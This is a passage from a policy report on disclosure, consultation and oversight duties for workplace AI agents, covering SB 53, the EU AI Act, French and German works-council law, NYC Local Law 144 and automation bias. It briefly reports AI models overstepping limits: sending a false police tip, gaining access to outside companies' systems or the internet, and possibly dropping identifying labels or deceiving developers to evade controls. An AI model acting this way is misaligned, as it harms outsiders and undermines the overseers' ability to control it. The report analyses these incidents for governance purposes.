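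The identifiers that Chan and colleagues discuss would also help. If the tip had carried such a label, with a contact at Anthropic, the police could have discarded it and complained to that contact. However, website owners may block every labelled agent, including useful ones, and an agent that gets around other restrictions might leave its label off. It is safer to have the network connection add the label than to ask the agent to do so.

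Ordinary employers mostly have an easier task than Anthropic had. The claims agent might ask a roofing firm for an estimate, request a report number from the police after a burglary and send payment instructions to a bank. The insurer knows these organisations, so it can write to them before the launch, explain which messages will come from an agent and give them the phone number of a person who can correct the agent. If the agent also searches the web for carpet prices, the insurer can't list every shop, but it can restrict the agent to reading pages. An employer that can't name the outsiders its agent may affect should treat this as a reason to cut the agent's permissions.

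### A White House demand without a penalty

On the day Anthropic published its report, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, stated that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". They told Anthropic to be fully open with the organisations involved and with the public, and to help those affected. Curi and colleagues note that the leaders did not say in their statement what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

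The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, its members did not discuss any new laws or rules. One of its vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. Until then, its demand rests mainly on political pressure, which may be enough for companies that want government contracts. That pressure is less likely to influence companies that use agents but do not develop AI, because the statement addresses developers.

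### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

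These developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default is every three months, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The public does not see these summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests. The office receives only a summary of the developer's own findings, so it has little way to notice what the developer missed.

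Developers must report what the law calls critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on such incidents without naming the companies.

Neither the false tip nor the visa applications would have come close to SB 53's thresholds. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts as a critical safety incident only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law also gives outsiders no right to be told that a model has used their systems. Its purpose is to inform a public authority about extreme risks while a model is still inside the company. Nobody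 would learn about the insurer's agent through SB 53, since the insurer does not develop models.

### The EU and the exemption for research

In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from a model's development, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. It is much less clear when these duties begin for a model that only the developer's own staff use.

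The Commission may soon have to take a position. By mid-October 2026 it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption protects them.

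Their argument has a good basis in the text. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Legislators wanted companies to find faults early, and companies might run fewer experiments if they feared a fine for each failure.

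But under Article 2(8), the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test has left the laboratory once a model acts on other people's computers. The companies would reply that the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which suggests a planned trial. A simulation connected to the internet by a misconfiguration does not fit that definition well. On this reading, the rule would bind a company that openly plans a field trial but not one whose model reaches the internet through carelessness, which legislators can hardly have wanted.

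The exemption is also weaker for models already on sale. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been out for months when it sent the false tip, so testing it was no longer pre-release testing. That does not settle the matter against Anthropic, because systemic-risk duties may not cover a smaller model, and a false tip in Philadelphia is hardly a systemic risk in Europe. The earlier incidents, in which models gained access to real companies' systems, would make a stronger case.

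Recital 97 of the Act suggests that a company can let staff use its model for purely internal processes without placing it on the market, provided that these processes are not essential for a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer whose employees write most of their product code with an unreleased model might struggle to meet the first condition. However, recitals only help interpret the law, and no court has ruled on this one. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are also expected to assess risks throughout a model's life, not just at release.

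Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required insurers to report major IT incidents to their supervisor, and to inform customers without undue delay if an incident affects their financial interests. The Act covers events that compromise the security of IT systems, so the insurer might have to report it if someone tricked the agent into paying false claims. It probably would not have to report that the agent had steadily underpaid for wet carpets while working as designed. The 15-person brokerage is exempt from these rules because of its size.

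### OpenAI's review before staff use

OpenAI has introduced a safeguard where the law is least certain. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI adopted the requirement after a research model gained limited internet access, an incident that led the company to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

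OpenAI's review comes earlier than the checks most laws provide, and it covers staff use as a deployment with its own risks. But the company reviews itself, and neither its employees' representatives nor any outside organisation has a right to be heard. OpenAI could also drop the review if a competitor moved faster. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI includes the review in its framework, California's attorney general can enforce it for as long as it stays there.

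Employers that only buy agents could adopt the same idea with little effort. Before the claims agent moves from closed claims to live ones, the insurer could require its head of claims to list everyone outside the company whom the agent can pay, refuse or contact, and decide how each will hear about a mistake.

### Confidentiality, cost and unknown outsiders

Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly because they had asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These reasons justify keeping names and technical details from the public, at least until the owners have fixed the flaws, but not from the organisations themselves or a regulator. The task force's demand for "full transparency" to the public goes too far if it includes the names. Still, secrecy leaves other website owners unable to tell whether a similar flaw puts them at risk. A regulator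 that received the full reports could warn them without identifying the affected organisations.

The work involved is a weaker objection than it first appears. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for earlier incidents, which few organisations could manage. But the insurer's agent handles 288 claims a day and sends a limited number of messages to outsiders, so one employee could check a sample every week. Notices also take up recipients' time, and a roofing firm that received an alert whenever any customer's agent changed would soon ignore them all. It makes sense to reserve individual notices for decisions against the recipient and errors that have reached them.

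Employers often cannot name in advance the people an agent will harm, but they may well know the group. In the insurer's test, the agent paid the wrong amount in 9% of water damage claims. The insurer could not predict which future customers would be affected, but it could tell everyone with such a claim that mistakes were common and offer a review by a handler. If it later found a pattern of underpayment, it could use its logs to identify whom to repay. Waiting for complaints would cost less, because many customers would accept the €500 without learning that an agent had made the decision.

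## When a change to an agent calls for fresh consultation

The insurer's notice to its staff describes the claims agent as it will be on 1 March. A year later, the supplier may have replaced the model, managers may have raised the payment limit to €5,000, and a third agent may be phoning customers. The handlers may also rely on the agent much more than they did at first, even if nobody has changed a setting. Consultation duties are mostly designed around a single introduction, so somebody has to decide which later changes call for another consultation. Two French judges have ruled on this question for software that uses AI and reached opposite results. In Germany, employers and works councils can settle the matter beforehand in a framework agreement, which sets standing rules for all AI systems of certain kinds.

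### Two French rulings on changed software

The order that suspended MedIAGen at the broadcaster France Télévisions on 2 September 2025 (25/53278) also dealt with Raiponse, a chatbot that staff had used for simple human resources questions since November 2022. The company had consulted its central CSE, which represents staff across all its establishments, before the launch. In March 2025 it gave 1,500 employees a new version that used a large language model instead of older language-processing software. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, in its *Ordonnance de référé* (2025), held that the new version did not require another consultation.

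The CSE feared that a wrong answer might lead employees to give up rights they had. The judge did not regard this risk as new, because only about 85% of the old version's answers had been right. The time that the chatbot might save HR staff had also come up before, in equally vague terms. In the judge's view, the new version simply covered more topics and documents. That description is generous, since the company's own papers also listed summaries, translations and drafting among the new functions. However, the CSE had not explained precisely how any of these would affect employees, and it might have won if it had.

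France Télévisions had never consulted on MedIAGen, the only other tool in the case, so the judge treated it as a first introduction even though staff were already using it. The judge gave the company 15 days to open a consultation and suspend the deployment, with a penalty of €1,500 a day for failing to do either. The CSE received no damages, because the company had serious grounds to dispute the duty. An employer can therefore rely on an earlier consultation to cover an update only if it held one.

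On 29 January 2026, the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre required consultation on replacement software in its *Ordonnance de référé* (25/02856). At CS Group France, an IT company with almost 2,000 employees in the country, only two business units used Whoz, a program in which staff recorded their skills and generated CVs. As the licence was running out, the company chose two replacements, Napta and Cornerstone Skills, and informed its central CSE without consulting it.

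The company argued that Whoz already contained AI and that the new programs did much the same things. The judge largely accepted this, although the list of functions came from Napta's supplier and proved little about Cornerstone Skills. But the minutes of a meeting with the CSE showed that the company planned to use the new programs differently. They would cover all employees, managers would encourage their teams to use them, and adoption would be "inevitable". The company would use the data for annual reviews, training and choosing staff for projects. Managers had not used Whoz in annual reviews. The judge ordered a consultation and suspended the deployment until it had taken place, with penalties of €500 a day.

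### A test based on effects

The two results look the wrong way round if only the technology is considered, because the chatbot received a new kind of model, while CS Group replaced one AI program with two others that had similar functions. CMS explains the Nanterre ruling by the effects on working conditions, and remarks that there apparently no longer has to be a new technology for a CSE to be consulted on the introduction of new technologies. That is a fair criticism of how the judge read the statute, but a test based on effects works rather well for agents, because an agent's share of the work can change completely while its software stays the same.

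The two rulings suggest four questions about any change to an agent:

- Did the employer consult on the original system, and for this use?
- Does the change affect people whom the system did not affect before?
- Will the employer use the results for something new, such as appraisals?
- Can employees still do their work without the system?

In a commentary for CMS, Loiseau approves of the chatbot ruling. Loiseau would generally require a new consultation only when an existing system has changed substantially, and suggests the Platform Work Directive's rule as a model. That rule refers to substantial changes in the *use* of automated systems, so CS Group would probably have had to consult under a similar rule too. The European Parliament's resolution of December 2025 goes further in one respect. Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues write in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a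 guide from the German digital industry association Bitkom, that it would extend consultation to updates that directly affect pay, appraisals, working conditions, task allocation or working time.

French law already sets a lower threshold for notice than for consultation. Under Article L. 2312-38, an employer must inform the CSE before making any change to automated personnel management, however small. This rule arguably covers an agent that distributes work among employees, so the insurer might have to report changes that don't require consultation.

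The effects of a change can be hard to prove in advance. CS Group's CSE won because managers had described their plans at a minuted meeting. But a new model can change how an agent treats claims without anyone planning it, and then the minutes will contain no useful evidence.

### How framework agreements deal with change

A framework agreement can save both sides from arguing over every update. In Germany it is voluntary, as Gehrmann and colleagues note. Unions and employers have both published suggestions for such agreements. Grasy's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a guide from the metalworkers' union IG Metall, offers clauses for works councils to adapt. Brenscheidt's *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) advises employers on behalf of the CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources. IG Metall also helps to run the office of Ranft and Wannöffel, so their university model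 is not a neutral compromise.

Brenscheidt recommends regulating categories of use, such as decision support, automation and profiling, because companies will replace any product named in an agreement within 18 months. The insurer's agreement could then cover "systems that settle claims", whichever model runs them. But a broad category can hide a large change. An agent whose payment limit rises from €1,000 to €5,000 still counts as automation, so the agreement should also state the limit.

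**Risk classes.** Gehrmann and colleagues propose a traffic-light scheme. An employer could introduce a green system after just informing the works council, a yellow one after approval by a special AI committee, and a red one only with the approval of the company-wide works council. Under Ranft and Wannöffel's model, a system without risk needs no further steps, while the two sides must check whether a high-risk one needs its own agreement. Both proposals borrow their classes from the EU AI Act. The claims agent is not high-risk under the Act, so an employer could easily mark it green even when it takes over 40% of the claims. Grasy's criteria suit it better because they include the effects on pay, health and the value of a job.

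**Which changes to report.** Brenscheidt says employers should renegotiate "material" changes and only announce the rest, giving the works council a fixed period to review them. Gehrmann and colleagues would exempt insignificant changes, such as bug fixes, and have the employer and works council agree on criteria for the others. Neither guide specifies what makes a change material.

Under the rule Grasy proposes, the works council must approve changes, but its approval counts as given if the kind and extent of the processing of employees' data stay the same. The council can ask for the current version number and check afterwards. This rule is easy to apply, but it has the same weakness as the German monitoring right. Raising the payment limit to €5,000 requires no new data about handlers, so it would be approved automatically under a clause that a union recommends. A works council could argue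 that the logs will now contain fewer of the handlers' decisions, which changes the extent of the processing, but it would be unwise to rely on that. Elsewhere in the guide, Grasy warns that the risk to jobs depends on how many people use a system and how many steps it completes by itself. The clause on changes would be stronger if it took both factors into account.

Ranft and Wannöffel would require the employer to tell the works council in advance about every change to a process. If a system already in use unexpectedly reduces the amount of work, the employer would also have to negotiate a reconciliation of interests and a social plan, even if the software has not changed.

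Grasy's clauses give the works council four weeks to ask for more information but set no deadline for its approval, and the employer may not use the system in normal operations until the council approves it. Pilots need limits on their duration and on the number of employees involved, and criteria that both sides have agreed beforehand. Gehrmann and colleagues want a fast-track procedure, and they want the council to tolerate pilots before it formally approves the system. For an employer with a new model every few months, this is probably the most important difference between the two guides.

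**Reviews and inspection.** Grasy expects people's use of AI systems to keep changing, because employers limit it more through instructions than through technical barriers. Grasy therefore proposes that the employer and works council set a review schedule for each system according to its risk. Either side could demand an extra review after an incident, and the works council could ask to see the settings at any time. Ranft and Wannöffel propose a similar right of inspection and would let the council bring in the data protection officer.

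Gehrmann and colleagues suggest giving the agreement an end date and an evaluation clause. However, Ranft and Wannöffel explain that in Germany, works agreements on matters of enforceable co-determination remain in force until a new agreement replaces them, but voluntary ones do not. So if a voluntary framework reached its end date, the handlers could lose its promises on retraining while the agent kept running. It would be safer to let the agent's permissions expire and keep the agreement in force.

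### Five changes at the insurer

The table shows what a framework agreement could sensibly require for five changes to the claims agent. National law may demand more.

| Change | Response | What could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Notice, with new test results | Consultation if errors or workload move beyond an agreed margin |
| Payment limit raised from €1,000 to €5,000 | Fresh consultation | Nothing, unless the increase is brief and affects few claims |
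| Access to handlers' calendars | Fresh consultation; in Germany, the works council's agreement | Notice may be enough outside Germany if the agent sees only "free" or "busy" |
| Third agent added | Notice, with two weeks to object | Consultation if it takes over handlers' work or receives data about them |
| Handlers accept 98% of proposals | Notice of the figure and a joint review | Consultation if handlers are missing errors, or if managers want to act on the figure |

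The organisation should give some notice of each of these changes. For a bug fix that doesn't change the agent's results, an entry in a log that the works council can read is enough.

Before switching to the new model, the insurer can test it on the same 5,000 closed claims. It should compare the results for each type of claim, because an average can hide a worse result for one type. If the overall error rate falls from 2% to 1.5% but the rate for water damage rises from 9% to 14%, most customers are better off, but the handlers take more calls about water damage.

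The insurer also needs time to discuss the results. The supplier of Raiponse stopped maintaining the old version on 28 February 2025, just before the new one went live, and France Télévisions argued that it could not return to it. The judge did not have to decide that point. Consultation on a new model achieves little if the old one is no longer available, so the insurer's contract should require several months' warning before the supplier withdraws a version.

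**The payment limit.** After launch, the handlers still have 432 claims a day, which is the work of 48 full-time posts. If half of these are valid claims for between €1,000 and €5,000, and take as long as the others, raising the agent's payment limit to €5,000 removes the work of another 24 posts, twice as many as the launch did. Those 216 claims would cost more than €216,000 a day, so the insurer would also have to raise the agent's daily limit of €150,000. A consultation held before the launch cannot cover this larger change unless the insurer discussed the higher limit then.

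Giving the agent access to handlers' calendars would take hardly any work away from anyone. The insurer might want it only to avoid sending an urgent claim to someone who is about to go on holiday. But a calendar can also reveal a medical appointment or a meeting with the works council, and the agent would be using data about handlers that it did not have before. This change would need approval under Grasy's clause, and the GDPR would require the insurer to tell each handler about the new use. Showing the agent only "free" or "busy" would remove most of the sensitive information, but in Germany the insurer would probably still need the works council's agreement, because the agent could record when each person was available.

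A third agent that translates foreign repair invoices would change little, and the insurer can add it to the list in its notice. One that phones customers for missing documents would take over part of a handler's job, so the insurer should consult again. The period for objections, which follows Brenscheidt's idea of a review window, lets the works council point out a difference that the insurer has overlooked. The insurer also promises in the notice that neither existing agent can bring in others. It should consult before lifting that restriction, because the agents could then add others without anyone at the company deciding on them.

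In the insurer's test, 6% of the agent's proposals on larger claims were wrong. At 432 claims a day, that is about 26 wrong proposals. Handlers who accept 98% of proposals change at most nine a day, so they accept at least 17 wrong ones, unless the agent has improved since the test. Experienced handlers could check whether it has by deciding a sample of claims without seeing the proposals.

The employer has made no decision here, so a law that requires consultation before a decision is of little use, but a review clause would still apply. If the sample shows that handlers are missing errors, the two sides can discuss whether they have enough time for each claim. Managers might instead take the 98% acceptance rate as proof that the agent no longer needs checking and propose a higher payment limit, which would require separate consultation. The insurer should calculate the acceptance rate for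 the whole department, because individual rates would turn a check on the agent into a rating of the handlers.

### Constant consultation and gradual change

If the supplier released a new model every three months and each release led to a full French consultation with an expert, the insurer would spend eight months of the year consulting. During those months, customers would put up with faults that the new version had already corrected. Brenscheidt warns that repeated negotiations over every retrained model can wreck a deployment schedule. Works councils have reason to share this employer's complaint. Ranft and Wannöffel note that councils in small and medium-sized firms often lack the time to study AI closely, because few or none of their members can do council work full time. If a council has to respond to every minor update, it will have less time to consider the €5,000 limit.

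If only large changes count, an employer can avoid consultation by making a series of small ones. An insurer that raised the payment limit from €1,000 by €250 a month would reach €5,000 after 16 months, and no single step would look substantial. This can happen without bad intent. MedIAGen had already reached hundreds of employees before the CSE demanded a consultation.

The two sides can deal with this by comparing the agent with its state at the last consultation instead of its state last month. For example, they could agree to consult again once the agent has taken over a further 5% of the department's working hours, equal to three posts. Averaging the hours over three months would prevent one storm from triggering a consultation. Any such threshold is arbitrary, and an employer could stop just below it, so the agreement should also provide for a yearly review whether or not the threshold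 is reached.

Urgent repairs need an exception. The insurer should be able to close a security hole at once and inform the works council the next day, and to cut the agent's powers immediately if payments go wrong. But lowering the agent's payment limit sends claims back to the handlers, so their daily target would have to fall at the same time.

A threshold based on working hours depends on data that only the insurer has. In its notice, the insurer promises to share the actual figures only once, on 1 June. The works council would need them every month, and the right to inspect the agent's settings itself.

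## Evidence on whether notice and consultation change decisions

A right to monthly figures helps the claims handlers only if the insurer sometimes acts on the works council's conclusions about those figures. The clearest evidence of influence would be a deployment that an employer altered, delayed or stopped after hearing from its workers. Better results for workers (fewer dismissals, a lighter workload) or for the firm (fewer wrong payments) would also count. Both kinds of evidence need a comparison with what the employer would have done without consulting. For example, if the insurer sets the payment limit at €1,000 after meeting its works council, its managers may have intended that limit before the meeting.

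French judges have suspended AI tools that employers were already using, and the Commonwealth Bank reversed 45 job cuts after its union disputed the figures. These employers would probably not have changed course unprompted. But we hear about such cases because they are dramatic, and they reveal little about the ordinary employer who sends a notice, holds a meeting and carries on. *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, the Oxford Internet Institute's outline of a new project on German works councils, says that workers' possible influence on firms' use of AI "remains largely unstudied".

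### The OECD experiment in three German firms

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), an OECD study, came closest to testing consultation directly. In a laboratory experiment, workers at three German manufacturing firms took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered to affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives were able to agree on a design they thought would keep the firm's productivity gains and improve the jobs.

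According to the published summary, the stakeholders "deem" the design to preserve those gains. Their judgement is good evidence that people with different interests can find a design they all support, which is a large part of the purpose of consultation, but much weaker evidence of what a factory would produce if it ran that design for a year. Aloisi and De Stefano cite the experiment as having found that consultation preserved productivity gains, which is a stronger claim than the one in the summary. Milanez calls for further research with more participants, sectors and countries to substantiate the findings.

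Two features of the experiment probably made agreement easier than it would be at the insurer. Researchers can change a simulation whenever they like, whereas the insurer may have signed a contract for a product with only a few adjustable settings. The experiment also dealt with software that manages people who keep their jobs, where a slower pace or a fairer allocation of tasks may cost the firm little. If the claims agent takes over the work of 12 full-time posts, the insurer cannot adjust the settings to keep that saving without leaving the handlers with less work. The two sides would then be negotiating over who bears a loss, though they could still agree on retraining or on cutting posts only as people retire.

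### German works councils in 2024 and 2025

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (2026) has the best figures on what happens in practice. Their institute, the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, commissioned telephone surveys of 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025. Interviewers spoke to a manager at every company and a works council member at just over half of them. The companies had at least 50 employees and came from manufacturing, energy and selected services, including insurance, so the invented insurer would fit the sample.

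In 2025, 53% of the works councils were involved in introducing new technology and 44% in monitoring its use, but only 35% were consulted while the company was still planning. None of these shares had changed significantly since 2024. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack describe two worlds of co-determination, a cooperative one in which management regularly involves the council in projects and a conflict-ridden one in which it does not. In the conflict-ridden world, the two sides typically disagree over how long pilots last, whether the council may bring in outside experts, and how the company monitors performance and handles data.

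About half the councils fell into each group, and both groups appeared in every industry surveyed. All these councils have much the same statutory rights, so the law alone cannot explain why management left so many of them out. A right still has some value if the council must enforce it each time, but a council with four members and no technical adviser may not do so very often.

| What works council members reported | 2024 | 2025 |
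|---|---|---|
| Enough information from management to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| Enough opportunities for training | 42% | 57% |
| No measures taken to build up expertise on AI | 70% | 51% |
| Use of the 2021 right to an outside expert | 16% | 17% |
| Disagreement with management over what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |
| A works agreement specifically on AI | 4 companies | 31 companies |

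Councils know more than they did, although most still do not think management tells them enough. They also reported that outside advice on introducing AI had become harder to get. This may be connected to the disagreement over definitions, because councils can more easily get the employer to pay for an expert if the system counts as AI.

The rise in AI agreements from 4 to 31 could partly reflect a different mix of companies, but Krzywdzinski and Wotschack also found an increase, from 2 to 12, among the 160 companies that took part in both years. The growth is therefore real, although 12 of 160 is still less than 8%. An agreement shows only that the two sides put something in writing. The survey does not show whether the council won a limit on monitoring that management resisted or signed rules that management wanted anyway.

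The managers' answers about jobs are more encouraging than many forecasts. Among companies that used AI and saw productivity gains, 82% spent the time saved improving products and reducing errors, 70% reduced overtime, and 40% cut staff. Every company in the survey had a works council, so there is no comparison group to show whether the councils contributed to these results.

The survey also shows why a cancelled project is not necessarily a success for workers. Forty companies had given up an AI application in IT after a pilot, 21 had done so in human resources and 15 in procurement. According to Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, in quite a few cases the companies had expected too much and the benefits did not materialise. If a works council had objected to one of these pilots, its objections may still have played no part in the decision to cancel.

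### How works councils gain influence

Case studies can show who changed a particular decision. Greco (2023) reports on research by Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady into call centres at a German and a Norwegian telecommunications company. The German works council had obtained the right to be consulted before the company bought new technology, and an outlook on the technology planned for the next two years. Two years' notice gives a council time to find an adviser and consider alternatives, which addresses the weakest point in the Weizenbaum figures. But the research concerned software for monitoring calls and managing performance, over which a German council has more power than over an agent's payment limit.

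*Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (January 2026) applies a similar method to newer tools. It compares works councils' attempts to influence the adoption and use of AI at three German information and communications technology companies, to investigate the conditions that give workers a say. All three councils work under the same statute in the same industry, so differences in their success have to come from elsewhere, such as their resources, their strategy or management's attitude. Three companies are too few to show how often works councils succeed, and technology companies are unusual because their employees may understand the systems as well as the managers do.

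Many works councils are hampered because the people they negotiate with cannot decide anything. *Negotiating artificial intelligence at the company level*, from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, points out that AI projects are often global, so the council's negotiating partners may be based abroad and unfamiliar with German co-determination. If the insurer belonged to a foreign group that had chosen one claims agent for all its subsidiaries, the local head of claims could discuss the handlers' daily target but perhaps not the agent's permissions.

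### Cause and selection

Companies that consult may differ in other ways from companies that do not. A manager who gets on well with the works council is more likely to involve it early and also more likely to retrain staff. A growing company can afford to do both. Researchers who simply compared its staff with those at a struggling competitor would attribute to consultation differences that money or good management may have caused.

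The bias can also make consultation look less effective than it is. Employees often organise or call in a union when they expect bad news, so some of the most intensive consultations happen where the outcome was always going to be poor. A survey could then find more job losses at companies that consulted, even if consultation had saved some jobs. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack report that employees were more accepting of AI where the company involved them and their council, but employees who liked the technology from the start may have found it easier to get involved.

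Researchers' choice of cases adds further selection bias. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (2025), a working paper for the International Labour Organization, presents cases from Europe, the Americas, the Caribbean, Asia and Africa. It is a valuable record of what workers' representatives have obtained, but it covers places where a dialogue took place, so it cannot show how many employers never held one.

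It is hard to tell from surveys which firms consult their workers. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries about algorithmic management. According to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, 63% of the firms claimed to consult workers, but these consultations were mainly with managers. An insurer that discussed its agent only with the head of claims and three team leaders could honestly give the same answer as one that spent two months consulting its works council.

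Economists have found a way to avoid the selection problem when studying an older right, employee seats on company boards. Until August 1994, German stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board. Parliament then dropped this rule for new companies with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Managers could hardly have chosen a founding date to suit a reform they did not know about, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to reflect managers' attitudes to employees. The companies with employees on the board did not pay higher wages, and they invested more capital, contrary to the fear that workers' influence drives investment away.

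*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviewed the wider evidence and found zero or small positive effects on workers and firms. One explanation it offers is that codetermination laws give workers little real authority. None of this research was about AI, and a minority of board seats is a different right from a veto over monitoring software. The research still suggests that consultation alone is unlikely to have very large effects in either direction.

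Researchers could do a similar study of agents. Where the 2002 directive's threshold of 50 employees applies, they could compare companies with 45 employees and companies with 55 as both introduced agents. They would have to check that employers were not keeping their headcount at 49 to avoid the duty. A large insurer could run a stronger test by introducing the same agent at 40 claims offices, consulting first at 20 of them chosen at random, and comparing errors, workloads and staff turnover after a year. In countries where all 40 offices have a right to be consulted, leaving out 20 would be illegal, and unions would have good reason to object, so the experiment would probably have to compare ordinary consultation with a more thorough version.

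### Notice alone: New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires notice but not consultation when employers use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers must commission an independent audit of the tool every year for bias by race and sex, publish a summary and notify the candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. The law does not ban tools that perform badly in the audit, but its supporters expected candidates to avoid employers with biased tools, and employers to respond by choosing fairer ones.

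Five months after enforcement began, 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13 (*Null Compliance*, 2024). These figures are now three years old, but a later study also found few audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, and only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had published one. The city kept no central register, so the search took hundreds of hours. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the two could be compared only because the researchers had saved copies.

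It does not follow that 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer

- relies on its output alone,
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses it to overrule a conclusion from other evidence, including a person's judgement.

Two companies can therefore use the same software while the law covers only one of them, depending on how much weight their recruiters give the score, which outsiders cannot observe. An employer may have no published audit because it does not use such a tool, decided that its tool falls outside the law, has never heard of the law, or chose to hide the result of an audit. The paper calls this situation null compliance. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they cannot tell how many of the others were required to.

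Employers with bad results also have the strongest reason not to publish them. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, while a published audit that revealed a large racial disparity could help applicants win a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more. The published audits mostly report that the tool selected each group at 80% or more of the rate for the most successful group, the usual rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. This may mean that most tools are fair, or that employers did not publish the less favourable audits. Gerchick and colleagues add that many results could fall below 80% if the audits included the candidates whose race or sex the employer did not know.

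The enforcing agency did little to find out. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and had not had a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department took an "education-first approach". The New York State Comptroller then audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

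Two complaints are poor evidence that there were only two problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was advised to complain to the employer in question. Applicants who never received a notice also usually have no reason to suspect that a computer was involved.

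The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. All 32 had published audits, so they were presumably among the more conscientious employers.

After the audit, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up another way to find violations. The Comptroller believes the law allows the department to look for violations without a complaint, but *Null Compliance* states that the law does not give it the power to investigate proactively.

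Enforcement has probably become stricter since then. The new commissioner, Samuel Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for bringing aggressive cases. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) described a department with a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and an early interest in algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools. Levine's AI strategy is to emphasise enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026), and a bill from May would give the department an AI office with its own complaints portal. It is not yet known whether applicants will see more notices as a result.

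New York has hardly tested whether notice changes employers' decisions, because few people there received a notice. Its experience shows how a notice duty can fail when only the employer knows whether it applies. The EU AI Act's duty to notify workers will have the same weakness from December 2027. A claims handler who receives no notice will not know whether this is because the agent ignores handlers' speed, because the insurer believes that a team leader really decides, or because nobody at the insurer has considered whether the duty applies.

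Agents make this harder because the allocation of work can shift without anyone changing the software. A better rule would require every employer that uses an agent in a department to tell the staff and, if it considers the agent outside the high-risk class, to explain why. The handlers could then check one claim ("the agent does not use your approval times") against what they see at work. Many harmless systems would also need a notice, but a sentence or two would be enough for most.

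### Whether human supervisors catch errors

Employers often respond to concerns about AI by promising that a person will check its output, as the insurer's handlers do with the larger claims. Researchers have studied such checks more extensively and more rigorously than consultation, and much of the evidence is discouraging.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. Some of its suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the least experienced and 46% among the most experienced.

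These figures give a sense of scale, although medical scans differ from insurance claims. The insurer's handlers receive about 26 wrong proposals each day. They would correct 12 if they matched the most experienced radiologists, and five if they matched the least experienced. They might do worse, because people tend to pay less attention when errors are rare, and errors are rarer at the insurer than in the experiment, where suggestions were wrong for 30% of the main set of scans.

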